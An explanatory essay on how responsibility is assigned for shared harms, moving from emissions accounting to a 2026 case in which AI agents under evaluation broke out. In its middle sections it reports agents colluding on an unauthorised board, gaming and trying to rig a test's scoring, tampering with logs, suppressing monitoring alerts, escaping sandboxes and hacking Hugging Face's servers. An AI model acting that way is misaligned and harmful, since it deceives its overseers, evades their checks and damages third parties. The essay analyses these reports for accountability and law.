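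Countries report their emissions to the United Nations by territory, which makes sense because a government can regulate the sources inside its borders. This method makes Britain's emissions look lower because Britain imports many of its manufactured goods. In the early 2020s, the emissions from producing what Britain consumed were more than a third higher than its territorial emissions. China's consumption emissions are lower than its territorial ones because it makes so much for export.

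In the best-known count by company, Richard Heede in 2014 traced 63% of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Of these, 50 were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned, and nine were industries run directly by governments, so counting by producer still attributes some of the emissions to states.

These accounts don't settle who is to blame. The mining company can say that it didn't burn the coal, and Britain can say that it has no authority over a Chinese mill. But having all three accounts makes it harder to overlook any party just because one method counts someone else.

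Researchers could count data labelling in the same way. They could assign an hour of a Kenyan annotator's work to Kenya, to the countries where people use the model, or to the developer that ordered the work. Hickel and colleagues similarly traced working hours from where people worked to where others consumed the result. Other AI harms are harder to count because they have no common unit like the tonne.

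### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the evaluator METR and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

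About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. They got into its servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

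The case of the 1,200 agents is simpler than that of the interview software, despite their number, because one company ran all of them and an agent can't pay damages.

A firm-level account best explains the break-in itself, because OpenAI decided to test agents with hacking skills, built the sandboxes and was responsible for watching them. But that account doesn't explain why similar incidents happened elsewhere. Anthropic has reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Shared training methods or competition between developers would explain that pattern better than one company's mistakes.

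A chain-level account explains why a test inside one company harmed another. OpenAI and Hugging Face were connected through the internet and the shared resources AI developers rely on, so a flaw at one could give access to the other. The harm couldn't have happened as it did without the flaw in Hugging Face's servers, but that doesn't put the company at fault, any more than a weak lock makes a householder responsible for a burglary. The *compute* supply chain explains much less. Whoever supplied OpenAI's chips or ran its data centres could have cut off the agents' computing, but probably couldn't have known what the agents were doing.

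A state-level account can show which rules applied and who could enforce them. It doesn't explain the causes well here, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California and were subject to the same state laws, but it explains what happened next much better.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is a claim about knowledge, and the liability model requires knowledge. The suit also cites OpenAI's October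 disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure shows a continuing problem, but it came too late to prove what the company knew in July.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This explanation is fair, and METR's other incidents support it, but a company that shares a fault with its competitors still has to answer for its own break-in. If OpenAI is right, though, a judgment against it alone would leave most of the problem in place.

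The state's legal theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the public at large and is well suited to harms with many contributors. Cities and counties in California used it against three companies that had promoted lead paint, without having to prove whose paint was on which wall. In 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million to make homes safe. That remedy was forward-looking, like Young's model, even though the companies were held liable for what they had done decades earlier.

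The European Union has moved more slowly. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The questions to Anthropic concern a model that gained access to three outside organisations. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines.

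California and the EU both targeted companies, although the harm passed through a chain of parties. Only the firm-level account points to a party that a court can order to pay or to change how it tests its models. The state-level account mostly points to governments that could have written better rules, but they are accountable to voters more than to Hugging Face. Under the chain-level account, several companies could take useful steps in future. METR, for instance, wants all AI developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

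A particular law may not cover even an obvious defendant. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Some argue that it exempts research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.
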